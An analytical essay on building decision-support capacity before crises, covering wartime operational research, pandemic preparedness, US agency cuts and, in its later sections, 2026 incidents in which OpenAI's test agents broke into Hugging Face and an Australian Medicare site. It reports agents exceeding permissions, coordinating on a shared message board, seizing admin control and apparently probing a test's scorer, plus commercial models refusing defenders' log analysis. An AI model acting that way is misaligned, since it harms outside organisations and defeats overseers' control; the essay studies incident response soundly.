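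| Channel to decision makers | New | Existing inside the agencies; publishing each bank's result was new | Existing NHS guidance to hospitals |
| Legal authority | Existing military command | Existing powers over bank holding companies | Existing drug regulator and ethics committees |

The Coastal Command section also had a model to copy. Radar scientists had been doing similar work at Fighter Command since September 1939, and their leader, Harold Larnder, advised on setting up the new section. The method required little calculation; Blackett, for example, used simple arithmetic to estimate the value of a single long-range bomber to the war effort (Military History Now, *Slide Rule Strategy*, 2023).

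RECOVERY had the most capacity already in place. *Lopinavir–ritonavir in patients admitted to hospital with COVID-19 (RECOVERY)*, the trial's paper on another of its drugs, reports that a national clinical research network supported the trial. A country without such a network could have copied the protocol in nine days but could not have found 176 hospitals ready to use it.

### Is improvisation a recombination of standing parts?

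These three cases suggest that improvisation succeeds when people quickly combine components that others took years to build. That would explain the teams' speed and make the cases weaker evidence against preparation than they first appear.

The explanation that improvised analysis works because of capacity built before the crisis may be true by definition. Every team uses people who learned something earlier, so anyone who looks hard enough at a success will find something that was in place before the crisis, and after a failure can always find something that was missing. The explanation therefore can't predict whether a team will succeed.

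The explanation becomes testable if someone commits to it before knowing the outcome. They would first list the components whose lead time is longer than the warning time. A component would count as standing only if people were already using it for a similar job, so a physicist would count as a trained analyst but not as an expert on U-boats. The explanation then predicts that a team lacking any item on the list will fail to produce sound analysis in time. A single clear success by such a team would refute this strict version, and several would make even a looser version hard to defend.

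None of the three teams had a record of accuracy, yet all three produced useful analysis, which counts against the strict version. Each had a partial substitute for such a record. Coastal Command could count sunk U-boats after every change. Randomisation protected RECOVERY's comparisons from the doctors' preferences, so nobody had to trust the organisers' past judgement. The stress test had the weakest substitute, since it relied on the published results and the Treasury's promise to cover any shortfall.

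A better version of the explanation is that a team needs a record of accuracy unless it has another way to check its results. The IHME model that the White House used in March 2020 fits this version, because it had neither a record nor a built-in check, and its narrow uncertainty intervals proved unreliable. But the explanation was revised after these cases were known, so only other cases can test it.

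Having the parts in place before a crisis is also not enough by itself. Germany had capable scientists, and its navy recorded its own operations, but its armed forces had no equivalent of operational research. The Air Ministry's history attributes this to the gulf between scientists and Nazi ideology. Lloyd and colleagues also cite the navy's admiration for individual U-boat aces and the personal command style of Karl Dönitz, who ran the submarine force. Commanders who want scientific advice can set up a channel for it quickly, as the British did when they brought scientists into their headquarters in months rather than years.

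Progress was much slower where a part really was missing. In 1941 Bomber Command wanted to know why its aircraft were being lost, but its scientists found the existing damage records completely inadequate and had to design a new form. In January 1942 they still had too few data for firm conclusions, and in February 1943 the command had to appoint trained inspectors because crews were filling in the forms badly. The scientists also found that explosions in part-empty fuel tanks were probably setting many bombers on fire, and that nitrogen could prevent these explosions. The command demanded nitrogen equipment in April 1943, but the first bomber to carry it flew a year later, and the equipment had defects.

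The successful teams also had time. The supervisors had about ten weeks, RECOVERY took three months to reach its dexamethasone result, and the anti-submarine scientists worked for years on decisions that recurred with every patrol and convoy. British ministers had to decide on a lockdown within days, with little chance to learn from a first attempt.

A fair test of the recombination explanation would start with a list of crises chosen without regard to how well the analysis turned out. One group of researchers would record which components existed on the first day of each crisis, using only documents written before it. A second group, who had not seen those records, would judge whether the analysis arrived in time and was right. If teams missing components that take a long time to build did as well as the others, the explanation would be wrong.

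## How capacity built early can fail

A country can have most of the components of decision-support capacity in place when a crisis begins and still be badly prepared. In January 2020 Britain had a pandemic strategy, had run a series of exercises and ranked second in the world for health security. *Module 1* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of Britain's Covid inquiry, concluded that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone this one. People can build capacity for the wrong event or let it run down, and a good rating can keep them from noticing.

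### Britain's plan for pandemic influenza

The Department of Health published its influenza pandemic strategy in November 2011, after a review of the mild swine flu pandemic of 2009. It was still Britain's only pandemic strategy when COVID-19 arrived, and nobody had updated it. The planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of those people would die if there was no effective treatment. In Britain's 2020 population of 67 million, that would mean about 837,500 deaths.

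The planners also assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, either where it emerged or after it reached Britain. The government therefore aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks, while encouraging healthy people to carry on as normal.

Such a plan affects which questions analysts work on. This is partly why Britain's modellers began 2020 by studying how to flatten the epidemic's peak. The Treasury had no economic strategy for a pandemic. George Osborne, who ran it until 2016, told the inquiry that as far as he knew, no Western treasury had planned for a population staying at home for months.

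Hallett found that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Van Der Meer (2023), in *COVID*, likewise says the key flaw was arguably the assumption that a new pandemic would resemble influenza. Matt Hancock, the health secretary in 2020, told the inquiry that it was a much bigger mistake to plan for the consequences of a pandemic instead of trying to prevent them.

The two mistakes are connected, because influenza is harder to contain. Suppose contact tracers need four days to reach the people an infected person has met. If those people typically pass the disease on after three days, roughly as with influenza, the tracers usually arrive too late. If they typically pass it on after six days, the tracers have two days to spare. Hancock has the better argument about the aim, since an influenza virus as deadly as the planners assumed would also have killed hundreds of thousands of people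 under their plan. But he had been responsible for the strategy since July 2018, so he had a reason to blame the doctrine he inherited.

### What the exercises tested

In October 2016 the British government tested its plans for an influenza pandemic in a three-day exercise called Cygnus. More than 950 people from government departments, the health service and local emergency bodies took part. The scenario was set in the pandemic's seventh week, with infection already widespread, so the exercise could not test whether Britain could have stopped the virus earlier.

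Cygnus still exposed weaknesses that mattered in 2020. Its organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic, and participants doubted that social care could look after the patients hospitals would need to discharge. Britain's care homes later suffered badly. The government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 detailed lessons when COVID-19 arrived, according to evidence given to the inquiry.

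Van Der Meer suggests that the 2016 exercises could have included a virus like SARS, the coronavirus that spread from China in 2002–03. That February, health officials had held a smaller exercise, called Alice, on an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. They discussed quarantine and protective equipment, but few pandemic planners seem to have used the results.

Hallett traces this to a division in the planning. The health service had a separate programme for rare, dangerous infections such as MERS, which routinely tested patients, traced their contacts and isolated them. Pandemic planners did not prepare to do the same on a large scale. Neither programme covered COVID-19, and the inquiry received no adequate explanation for the gap.

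### One hazard or many

Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser in 2020, told the inquiry that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every eventuality, but some "generic capabilities" are useful in many. A laboratory network can test for several viruses, and the Imperial team adapted an influenza simulation to COVID-19 within weeks.

Preparing for one hazard can be a better investment than preparing for several. Suppose that over ten years there is a 20% chance of an influenza pandemic and a 10% chance of another respiratory pandemic. The same money could buy a measure that prevents £10 billion of harm from influenza only, or one that prevents £7 billion of harm from either. On average, the influenza measure prevents £2 billion of harm and the broader one £2.1 billion. If the chance of the other pandemic is only 5%, the broader measure prevents £1.75 billion on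 average, and the influenza measure is better.

Britain's emphasis on influenza was therefore defensible. Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the biggest predictable threat from a pathogen, but objects that planners effectively excluded other pathogens. Planners who had chosen SARS as their model would also have made an important mistake, because infection without symptoms was common with COVID-19 but not with SARS. Several Asian countries that had fought SARS nevertheless responded quickly in 2020 with testing and quarantine. Their preparation was useful because it included measures they could also use against a somewhat different virus.

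Generic planning can also become an excuse for vagueness. Hallett criticises the British government for promising, in its 2022 resilience framework, to "consider a range of options" without saying how or when. The Treasury told the inquiry that it lacked the resources to write detailed plans for every contingency. Hallett recommends preparing a range of scenarios and policy options, and reassessing the whole strategy at least every three years.

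Scientists can also prepare research in advance, by drafting the protocol for a "hibernated" study and adapting it when an outbreak begins. Between 2009 and January 2020, Britain committed about £3.8 million to nine contracts for such studies, through a research institute that spends more than £1 billion a year. None of them covered the national survey that measured how many people were infected with COVID-19, so statisticians had to start it from scratch.

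### Staff and money at three American agencies

The Office of Financial Research, which supplies American financial regulators with data, has been cut twice. In August 2018 it told 40 employees they would lose their jobs, as part of a plan to cut its budget by about a quarter, according to Competition Policy International's *Trump administration shrinks finance watchdog*. It then grew again until 2025, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*.

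| Fiscal year (to September) | Staff (full-time equivalent) | Spending ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 111 | 70.5 |
| 2023 | 134 | 98.9 |
| 2024 | 162 | 119.1 |
| 2025 | 189 | 100.5 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 72 | 85.5 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 72 | 62.0 |

The office's workforce shrank by 47% in 2025, but the staff figure for that year doesn't show the start of this latest cut because many people who had agreed to resign probably stayed on the payroll for months. Spending falls more slowly than staff in 2026 because the office is paying about $23.5 million for severance and other one-time costs of the cut. Its data centre's staff is due to fall from 29 to 10.

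Large financial companies fund the office through fees, so it does not depend on Congress for its annual budget, but the Treasury still decided to shrink that budget. The law makes the office hard to abolish but does little to prevent budget cuts. In 2025, Congressional Republicans tried to eliminate most of the office, arguing that it duplicated work the regulators' council could do itself, but the Senate's rules adviser kept the provision out of the bill, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). More than 50 former officials and academics, including former Federal Reserve chairs, had signed a letter defending the office.

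Treasury says the reorganisation will make the office more efficient. In a report quoted by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, the office says AI has helped it work with fewer people. This may be true of routine work. But the office added about 20 people a year between 2021 and 2025, and at that rate it would take about six years to get from 72 staff back to 189.

The US National Weather Service, which runs the hurricane centre, lost a smaller share of its staff. In May 2025 five of its former directors wrote in an open letter that about 550 people had left since the start of the year, more than 10% of the workforce. Some offices launched fewer weather balloons. In July, floods in Texas killed more than 130 people, and in August the service was allowed to hire up to 450 people. The administration also proposed abolishing NOAA's research arm, which develops better forecasting methods,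 but Congress refused.

The CDC's Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics is the youngest of the three. CDC announced it in August 2021 with $200 million in temporary emergency pandemic money, and Congress gave it about $50 million in regular funding for 2023. For 2026 the administration proposed cutting CDC's budget by about half, which would have strained all of the agency's work, including forecasting.

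### Does daily use protect capacity from cuts?

The comparison suggests that capacity in daily use survives cuts better than capacity held in reserve. Millions of people check a weather forecast every morning, and the weather service could start rehiring within months of its cuts. Few people would notice if the Office of Financial Research stopped publishing.

The office was in regular use rather than held in reserve. In 2025 it kept 99% of its public monitors up to date, answered all of the council's research requests on time, and finished the repo data collection that regulators had wanted since 2012. Regular use did not protect it because its users were a small group of specialists.

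Statistical agencies are harder to reconcile with the idea that regular use protects capacity. Investors, employers and the Federal Reserve use American jobs and inflation figures every month. Yet *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Census Bureau, which produce many of these figures, have lost many staff. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices in three cities, including Buffalo, but most users saw no change because it kept publishing a national inflation rate.

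A more defensible claim is that capacity survives when many people depend on it, can tell quickly when it gets worse, and can complain to whoever controls the budget. But the evidence for this comes from only a handful of agencies, most of them cut by one administration within two years. The Texas floods may also have helped the weather service more than its daily forecasts did.

Ordinary performance figures may not reveal the damage in time. The Office of Financial Research exceeded its targets in the year it lost nearly half its workforce, and the hurricane centre's track errors in the 2025 season were smaller than its five-year average. Machines and experienced people can keep routine work going for a while. The losses show up later, when something breaks or nobody has time to investigate an unfamiliar danger.

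Reserve capacity can disappear even more quietly. Ferguson served from 2008 to 2011 on a scientific committee that advised the British government on pandemic influenza. Its successor, which covered new respiratory viruses in general, began work only in 2014, and he told the inquiry there had been a gap between the two. Scientists first identified MERS in June 2012, probably during that gap. The modelling subgroup, on which Ferguson has sat since 2008, survived and was ready to meet in January 2020, perhaps because its members had modelling work of their own between pandemics.

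### The index that ranked America and Britain highest

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. Their researchers used public documents to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, then turned the answers into a score out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The average was 40.2, and the publishers warned that no country was fully prepared.

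At a White House briefing on 26 February 2020, President Trump held up a chart of the ranking. Whether the index changed any decision is unclear, and Hallett suggests only that it might have reassured the British government. In her view, the right question was what Britain was prepared for, and the only honest answer was carrying out the 2011 strategy.

An average also suits this subject badly, because one weak component could make the others nearly useless. A country that scores 90 on five components and 10 on the sixth averages 77, close to Britain's score. Its geometric mean (the sixth root of the product of the six scores) is 62. The United States came first overall in 2019 despite ranking 175th for access to health care.

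Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared the index's scores with wealthy countries' results early in the pandemic and found that the index did not predict which countries did well. This was a difficult test because these countries' scores are fairly close together, so geography, luck and political choices could easily outweigh the differences.

Comparisons across the whole world have the opposite problem, since countries with high scores tend to count deaths more completely. Suppose one country has 2,000 COVID-19 deaths per million people and records 95% of them, while another has 2,500 and records 20%. The official figures are 1,900 and 500, so the country with the higher death rate appears to have about a quarter of the other's. High-scoring countries also tend to have older populations, who are more likely to die from the virus.

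The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators (*The Lancet*, 2022) studied 177 countries, using estimates that accounted for missed infections and age. They found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) compared scores on the Global Health Security Index with age-adjusted excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality, although the United States did much worse than its score implied.

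Some of Ledesma's co-authors had helped produce the index, which is a reason for caution but doesn't make their method wrong. Excess deaths are probably the better outcome to use because they don't depend on how many people a country tested. In many poorer countries, though, researchers have to estimate excess deaths with a statistical model, so part of the disagreement is about models. The index may separate countries with almost no health system from those with a working one, but nobody has shown that it predicts which of two wealthy countries will handle a pandemic better, although people used it that way in early 2020.

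### Paying for a crisis that never comes

Hallett argues that the cost of COVID-19 proves that money spent on preparing "will be vastly outweighed by the cost of not doing so". One official estimate is that the British government will spend more than £376 billion on the pandemic. But better preparation would have prevented only part of that cost, and a government that prepares for pandemics also has to consider other hazards, many of which will not happen.

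The usual way to judge whether capacity is worth funding is to multiply the yearly chance of a crisis by the harm the capacity would prevent, then compare the result with its yearly cost. If a financial crisis costs $5 trillion and has a 2.5% chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $125 billion a year. An office that costs $100 million a year, about what the Office of Financial Research spent in 2025, pays for itself if it reduces that loss by 0.08%.

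This is a weaker case for the office than it looks, because almost any proposal to prevent financial crises would pass the same test, and no one could measure an effect of 0.08%. The money might also do more elsewhere. Regulators already had most of the data they needed on Silicon Valley Bank, so hiring more bank examiners with the confidence to act might have helped more.

A long quiet period doesn't show whether an office built to prepare for crises is useful. If the chance of a crisis is 2.5% each year, the probability of 20 years without one is about 60% (0.975^20), so a useful office and a useless one would probably both see no crisis in that time. An agency that also does something valuable in ordinary years, such as forecasting storms, can show taxpayers a return without waiting for a catastrophe.

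Preparing for the wrong thing can be expensive. The National Audit Office reported in 2013 that Britain had spent £424 million stockpiling Tamiflu, an influenza drug. That is more than 100 times what the government committed to hibernated studies in the decade before COVID-19, and the drug did not work against a coronavirus. Buying it may still have been sensible, because an influenza pandemic was the more likely threat and the drug might have saved lives in one.

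Officials also have limited attention. In 2018 and 2019 the British government moved staff from pandemic planning to preparing for a no-deal departure from the European Union, and some of the work arising from Cygnus stopped. Britain left with a deal in January 2020, just as the new virus was spreading. Some of the preparation still proved useful, because officials had learned more about medicine supplies. A fair judgement of the move has to use the odds in 2018, when a no-deal departure was possible within months and nobody knew when a pandemic would come, even though the move looks like a mistake in hindsight.

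## Who could analyse the AI incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, while OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with computer tools), the agents broke into other organisations' computers without being told to. Their targets included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Hugging Face intrusion was closer to an AI emergency, because serious harm was under way. Australian ministers described the Medicare breach as minor, and it was long over when they heard about it.

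### How two companies found the same intruder

AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. The company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort real alerts from noise, caught the intrusion. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and told the public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then its staff knew that AI agents were responsible, but not whose they were.

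The staff used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the days they say it would usually take. They first tried commercial AI models, but these refused to process real attack code because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. They advise other companies to choose and check such a model before an incident.

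OpenAI's technical report lists earlier warnings. On 26 May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. The responders shut it down and rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

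OpenAI had the data and the people to recognise trouble, but communication was weak between those who saw it and those who could stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

The alert that finally led to a full response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended, and concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and contacted the company. OpenAI had also contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies had been investigating the same incident separately. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response and had found the address of an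 OpenAI server. OpenAI announced its agents' role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

### What METR and Redwood could see

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its technical findings. It also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, to examine how the agents behaved. They agreed terms on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms and their limits in unusual detail.

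The three investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They spoke with nine researchers and received 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. They could not question the main model involved. They also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to request each dataset.

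For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, they received a much larger set, chosen by a simpler search. They checked its coverage by taking 100 random messages and looking for the transcript that had produced each one. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant traffic.

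OpenAI set the period under study and could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could state whether the redactions hid something important. The agreement listed seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. It did not cover whether the company's safeguards worked, how well it had handled the incident, or whether its planned fixes would prevent another. A government deciding whether to let the tests resume would have needed those answers most. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had earlier proposed investigations that would also trace such behaviour to its causes in training, and acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months.

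Still, without the outside analysis, readers would not have known that OpenAI's explanation of the attack was open to dispute. On 21 July OpenAI had described the attack as an attempt to get the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that it was mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI largely kept to its own explanation in its report, which came out on 26 August, the same day as theirs.

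The investigators had more material than they could read, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators found errors in those pages, could not check everything, and could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also judged that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the same time without AI.

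In a comment on the copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* posted to the forum LessWrong, one reader called the terms extremely restrictive. The reader wanted legislators to compel access after serious incidents, like the access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. This would address the arrangement's main weakness, that OpenAI could have said no. It might also slow the first findings if lawyers fought over each request, whereas the investigators said OpenAI's researchers were forthcoming.

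### Twelve weeks before Australia knew

The Medicare breach took place on 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia. Services Australia, the agency that runs the website, did not notice it. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public inbox that receives security tips.

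That is 84 days, about 55 before OpenAI's record and 29 between the record and the email. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that this was a mistake. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the email.

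Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages. Services Australia's security staff read the email nearly 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told Australia's digital intelligence agency, and took the website offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier in the year, heard about it only on 19 September. A minister's representative had texted the agency's security chief that day to ask whether he had involved the institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised".

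| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare website |
|---|---|---|
| Agents gain access | 11 July | 18 June |
| The organisation notices | By 16 July, through its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI identifies its agents' role | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learns of the breach | 16 July | Late September |
| Results of an outside or official review | 26 August | 10 November, recommendations only |

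OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. It had reason to be quick, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was looking for the culprit. Services Australia didn't know there was anything to look for. Two cases can't establish that monitoring by the victim makes developers report sooner, but they show how much a government without its own detection depends on the developer's willingness to tell it.

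### Which components existed

| Component | In place before the incidents | Missing, or arranged afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Each organisation's own logs | Outside access to OpenAI's transcripts, one request at a time |
| Methods | Security monitoring and METR's and Redwood's ways of studying AI behaviour | A way to analyse about 1,200 agents acting together |
| Trained people | Security teams, evaluators, Australia's AI Safety Institute | More than three outside investigators |
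| Record of accuracy | None for investigations of this kind | A check on coverage, but not on the conclusions |
| Channel to decision makers | On-call staff at OpenAI, a public inbox in Australia | Clear rules for escalating warnings |
| Legal authority | Each company's control over its own systems | An outsider's right to see records, an Australian duty to report |

The people and many of the methods were ready after years of development. Access needed only OpenAI's permission, so a team could start work within weeks of the attack. But if a company refuses permission, investigators could wait indefinitely. The team had only six days, which was enough to describe the agents' behaviour. The report came out 46 days after the attack began, so it could inform decisions about restarting tests but not the first decisions about containing the agents.

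### An instrument that ran out of long tasks

Evaluators also had an established way to measure what AI agents can do. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because its test set had few tasks that long.

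Suppose a test set has only five tasks longer than 16 hours, and a model would solve half of all such tasks. It has a 19% chance (6/32) of solving at least four of the five, and the same chance of solving at most one. So more than a third of the time, evaluators would think it much stronger or weaker than it is. With 50 tasks, errors of that size would almost never happen.

Longer tasks take work to prepare. If an expert needs 40 hours for each of 50 new tasks, timing one expert on each takes 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. Several experts could share the work, but the test might not stay useful for long. In January METR estimated that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024, and at that rate they would grow from 16 hours to 40 in about four months. A fixed set of tasks loses value as models improve, whereas a hurricane archive becomes more useful every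 season because storms don't adapt to forecasters.

The measure also assessed only one agent at a time. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that shared a message board in July reached milestones that similar agents would probably not have reached alone. Even a perfect measurement of each model's time horizon would not have captured this.

### What companies and governments set up afterwards

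The arrangements made since then differ in whether outsiders can insist on seeing a company's records. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what was redacted.

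Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of biological and chemical risks, needs approval to publish. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Under all these agreements, the companies still decide whether to pause or release a model. But because of them, METR, at least, could start the next investigation at Anthropic without weeks of negotiation.

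OpenAI is also writing rules on which warning signs staff must escalate and who may stop a test. These rules would address the failures of 27 June and 5 July if staff follow them. Kwon said OpenAI now tells affected organisations immediately, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Anthropic says it pledged in the accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so it gives the government no legal power to demand records from a company that stops cooperating.

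The European Union's AI Act does give a public authority that power. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to request documents and information from developers of general-purpose AI models, and to evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for not complying. The Commission does not need a company's invitation, but a formal request with a deadline suits an inquiry better than an intrusion in progress.

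After a summit in September, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, through which either government can warn or question the other. Each can pass on only what it knows, so a similar channel would not have helped Australia in July, when neither its government nor OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach.

Australia's review ended on 10 November, when the government accepted all 18 recommendations. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The government did not publish the findings, and Services Australia helped carry out the review even though it covered the agency's own response. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government also plans a regulator that can test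 models independently and penalise companies, but the legislation is not due until 2027. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that until then developers can largely decide whether to disclose a breach.

### Did anyone use epistemic AI to decide?

Hugging Face's staff used AI to detect and reconstruct the attack, and METR's and Redwood's investigators could not have finished without it. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day using its models to search about 50 petabytes of records for similar incidents. It has notified more than 100 organisations.

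Hugging Face came closest to using epistemic AI for decisions, because its analysis identified which credentials the attacker had touched and its staff then had to replace them. No published account of either incident describes a minister, a chief executive or an official asking an AI system to forecast what would happen or to compare the options. Some may have done so without recording it, and the Australian documents cover only one government's response.

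Such a tool may not have helped them. OpenAI's on-call staff on 27 June had already traced the alert to the right test. A reliable forecast of what the agents would do next might have helped them make a better decision, if anyone could have produced one. In Australia, software that read the inbox might have saved a day and a half, but OpenAI had already taken four weeks to send the email.

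## The argument for having epistemic AI ready before an emergency

In the AI incidents of 2026, people used AI mainly to work out what had happened. Several writers think decision makers in a worse emergency will also want AI's help with forecasts and choices, and that someone should build the tools beforehand. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argued this in a 2025 piece for Forethought, and Lukas Finnveden made a related argument there in 2024. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025) makes the same case to readers of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. Another proposal is to give political leaders a free forecasting tool for ordinary questions, so that they are already using it when they suddenly face a major decision about AI.

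Put together, the case has four premises.

1. Epistemic AI would improve some of the decisions people make in an AI emergency. Finnveden thinks most of the risk of AI seizing control comes from avoidable mistakes. He says his estimate of that risk would more than halve if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about it.
2. Warning time may be shorter than the lead time of the slowest component. Qureshi expects that people may have to make decisions in months that once played out over years.
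3. People can build the slow components now, and those components will still be useful when the emergency comes. Finnveden wants AI systems to start building a record of accuracy early.
4. Building early does not cost more than it gains. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt add that anyone can start without permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology may need wide agreement.

Nobody has to show that the warning will be short, only that it could be, because early building is a kind of insurance.

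### How good AI forecasters have become

Forecasting offers the clearest evidence about epistemic AI because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The human standard is the superforecaster, someone with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a study in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted those 60 days away.

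AI systems have nearly caught up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, ForecastBench. The test draws its questions from data series such as share prices and from prediction markets, where people bet on events. As recently as February, the median superforecaster surveyed expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

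The forecasting platform Metaculus runs separate contests between a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best AI bots, on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' average score in each contest, where zero is a tie and a negative score means the Pros won.

| Contest | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
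| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was so small that chance could easily explain it. But those figures are for the ten best bots, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08, so someone choosing a forecasting tool still needs to know which ones have a good record.

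In *Not So Fast* (2026), Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. It objects that ForecastBench's human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people who worked largely alone, although teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as those forecasts age.

Good Judgment's more serious objection is that the AI systems may be copying market prices. On market questions they can see the current betting price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) calculated that 442 forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the price they were given, and that none, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it.

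Copying a good prediction market's price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but an emergency may raise questions that no market covers, such as whether a company's agents will reach a hospital's backup files by noon.

### From a forecast to a decision

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a company finds its agents active inside a hospital group's computers. To decide what to do, the staff need to know how likely patient records are to be lost this week if they cut the agents off, and how likely if they keep watching. A single estimate of 60% would be alarming but wouldn't help them choose.

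Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the post expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose companies lose records in all of ten severe incidents and none of ten mild ones, whatever they do. If they cut the agents off immediately in eight of the severe incidents and two of the mild ones, they lose records in 80% of the incidents with an immediate cut-off and 20% of the others. A system that learned from these cases would correctly associate cutting agents off immediately with losing records, but a manager might wrongly conclude that waiting was safer.

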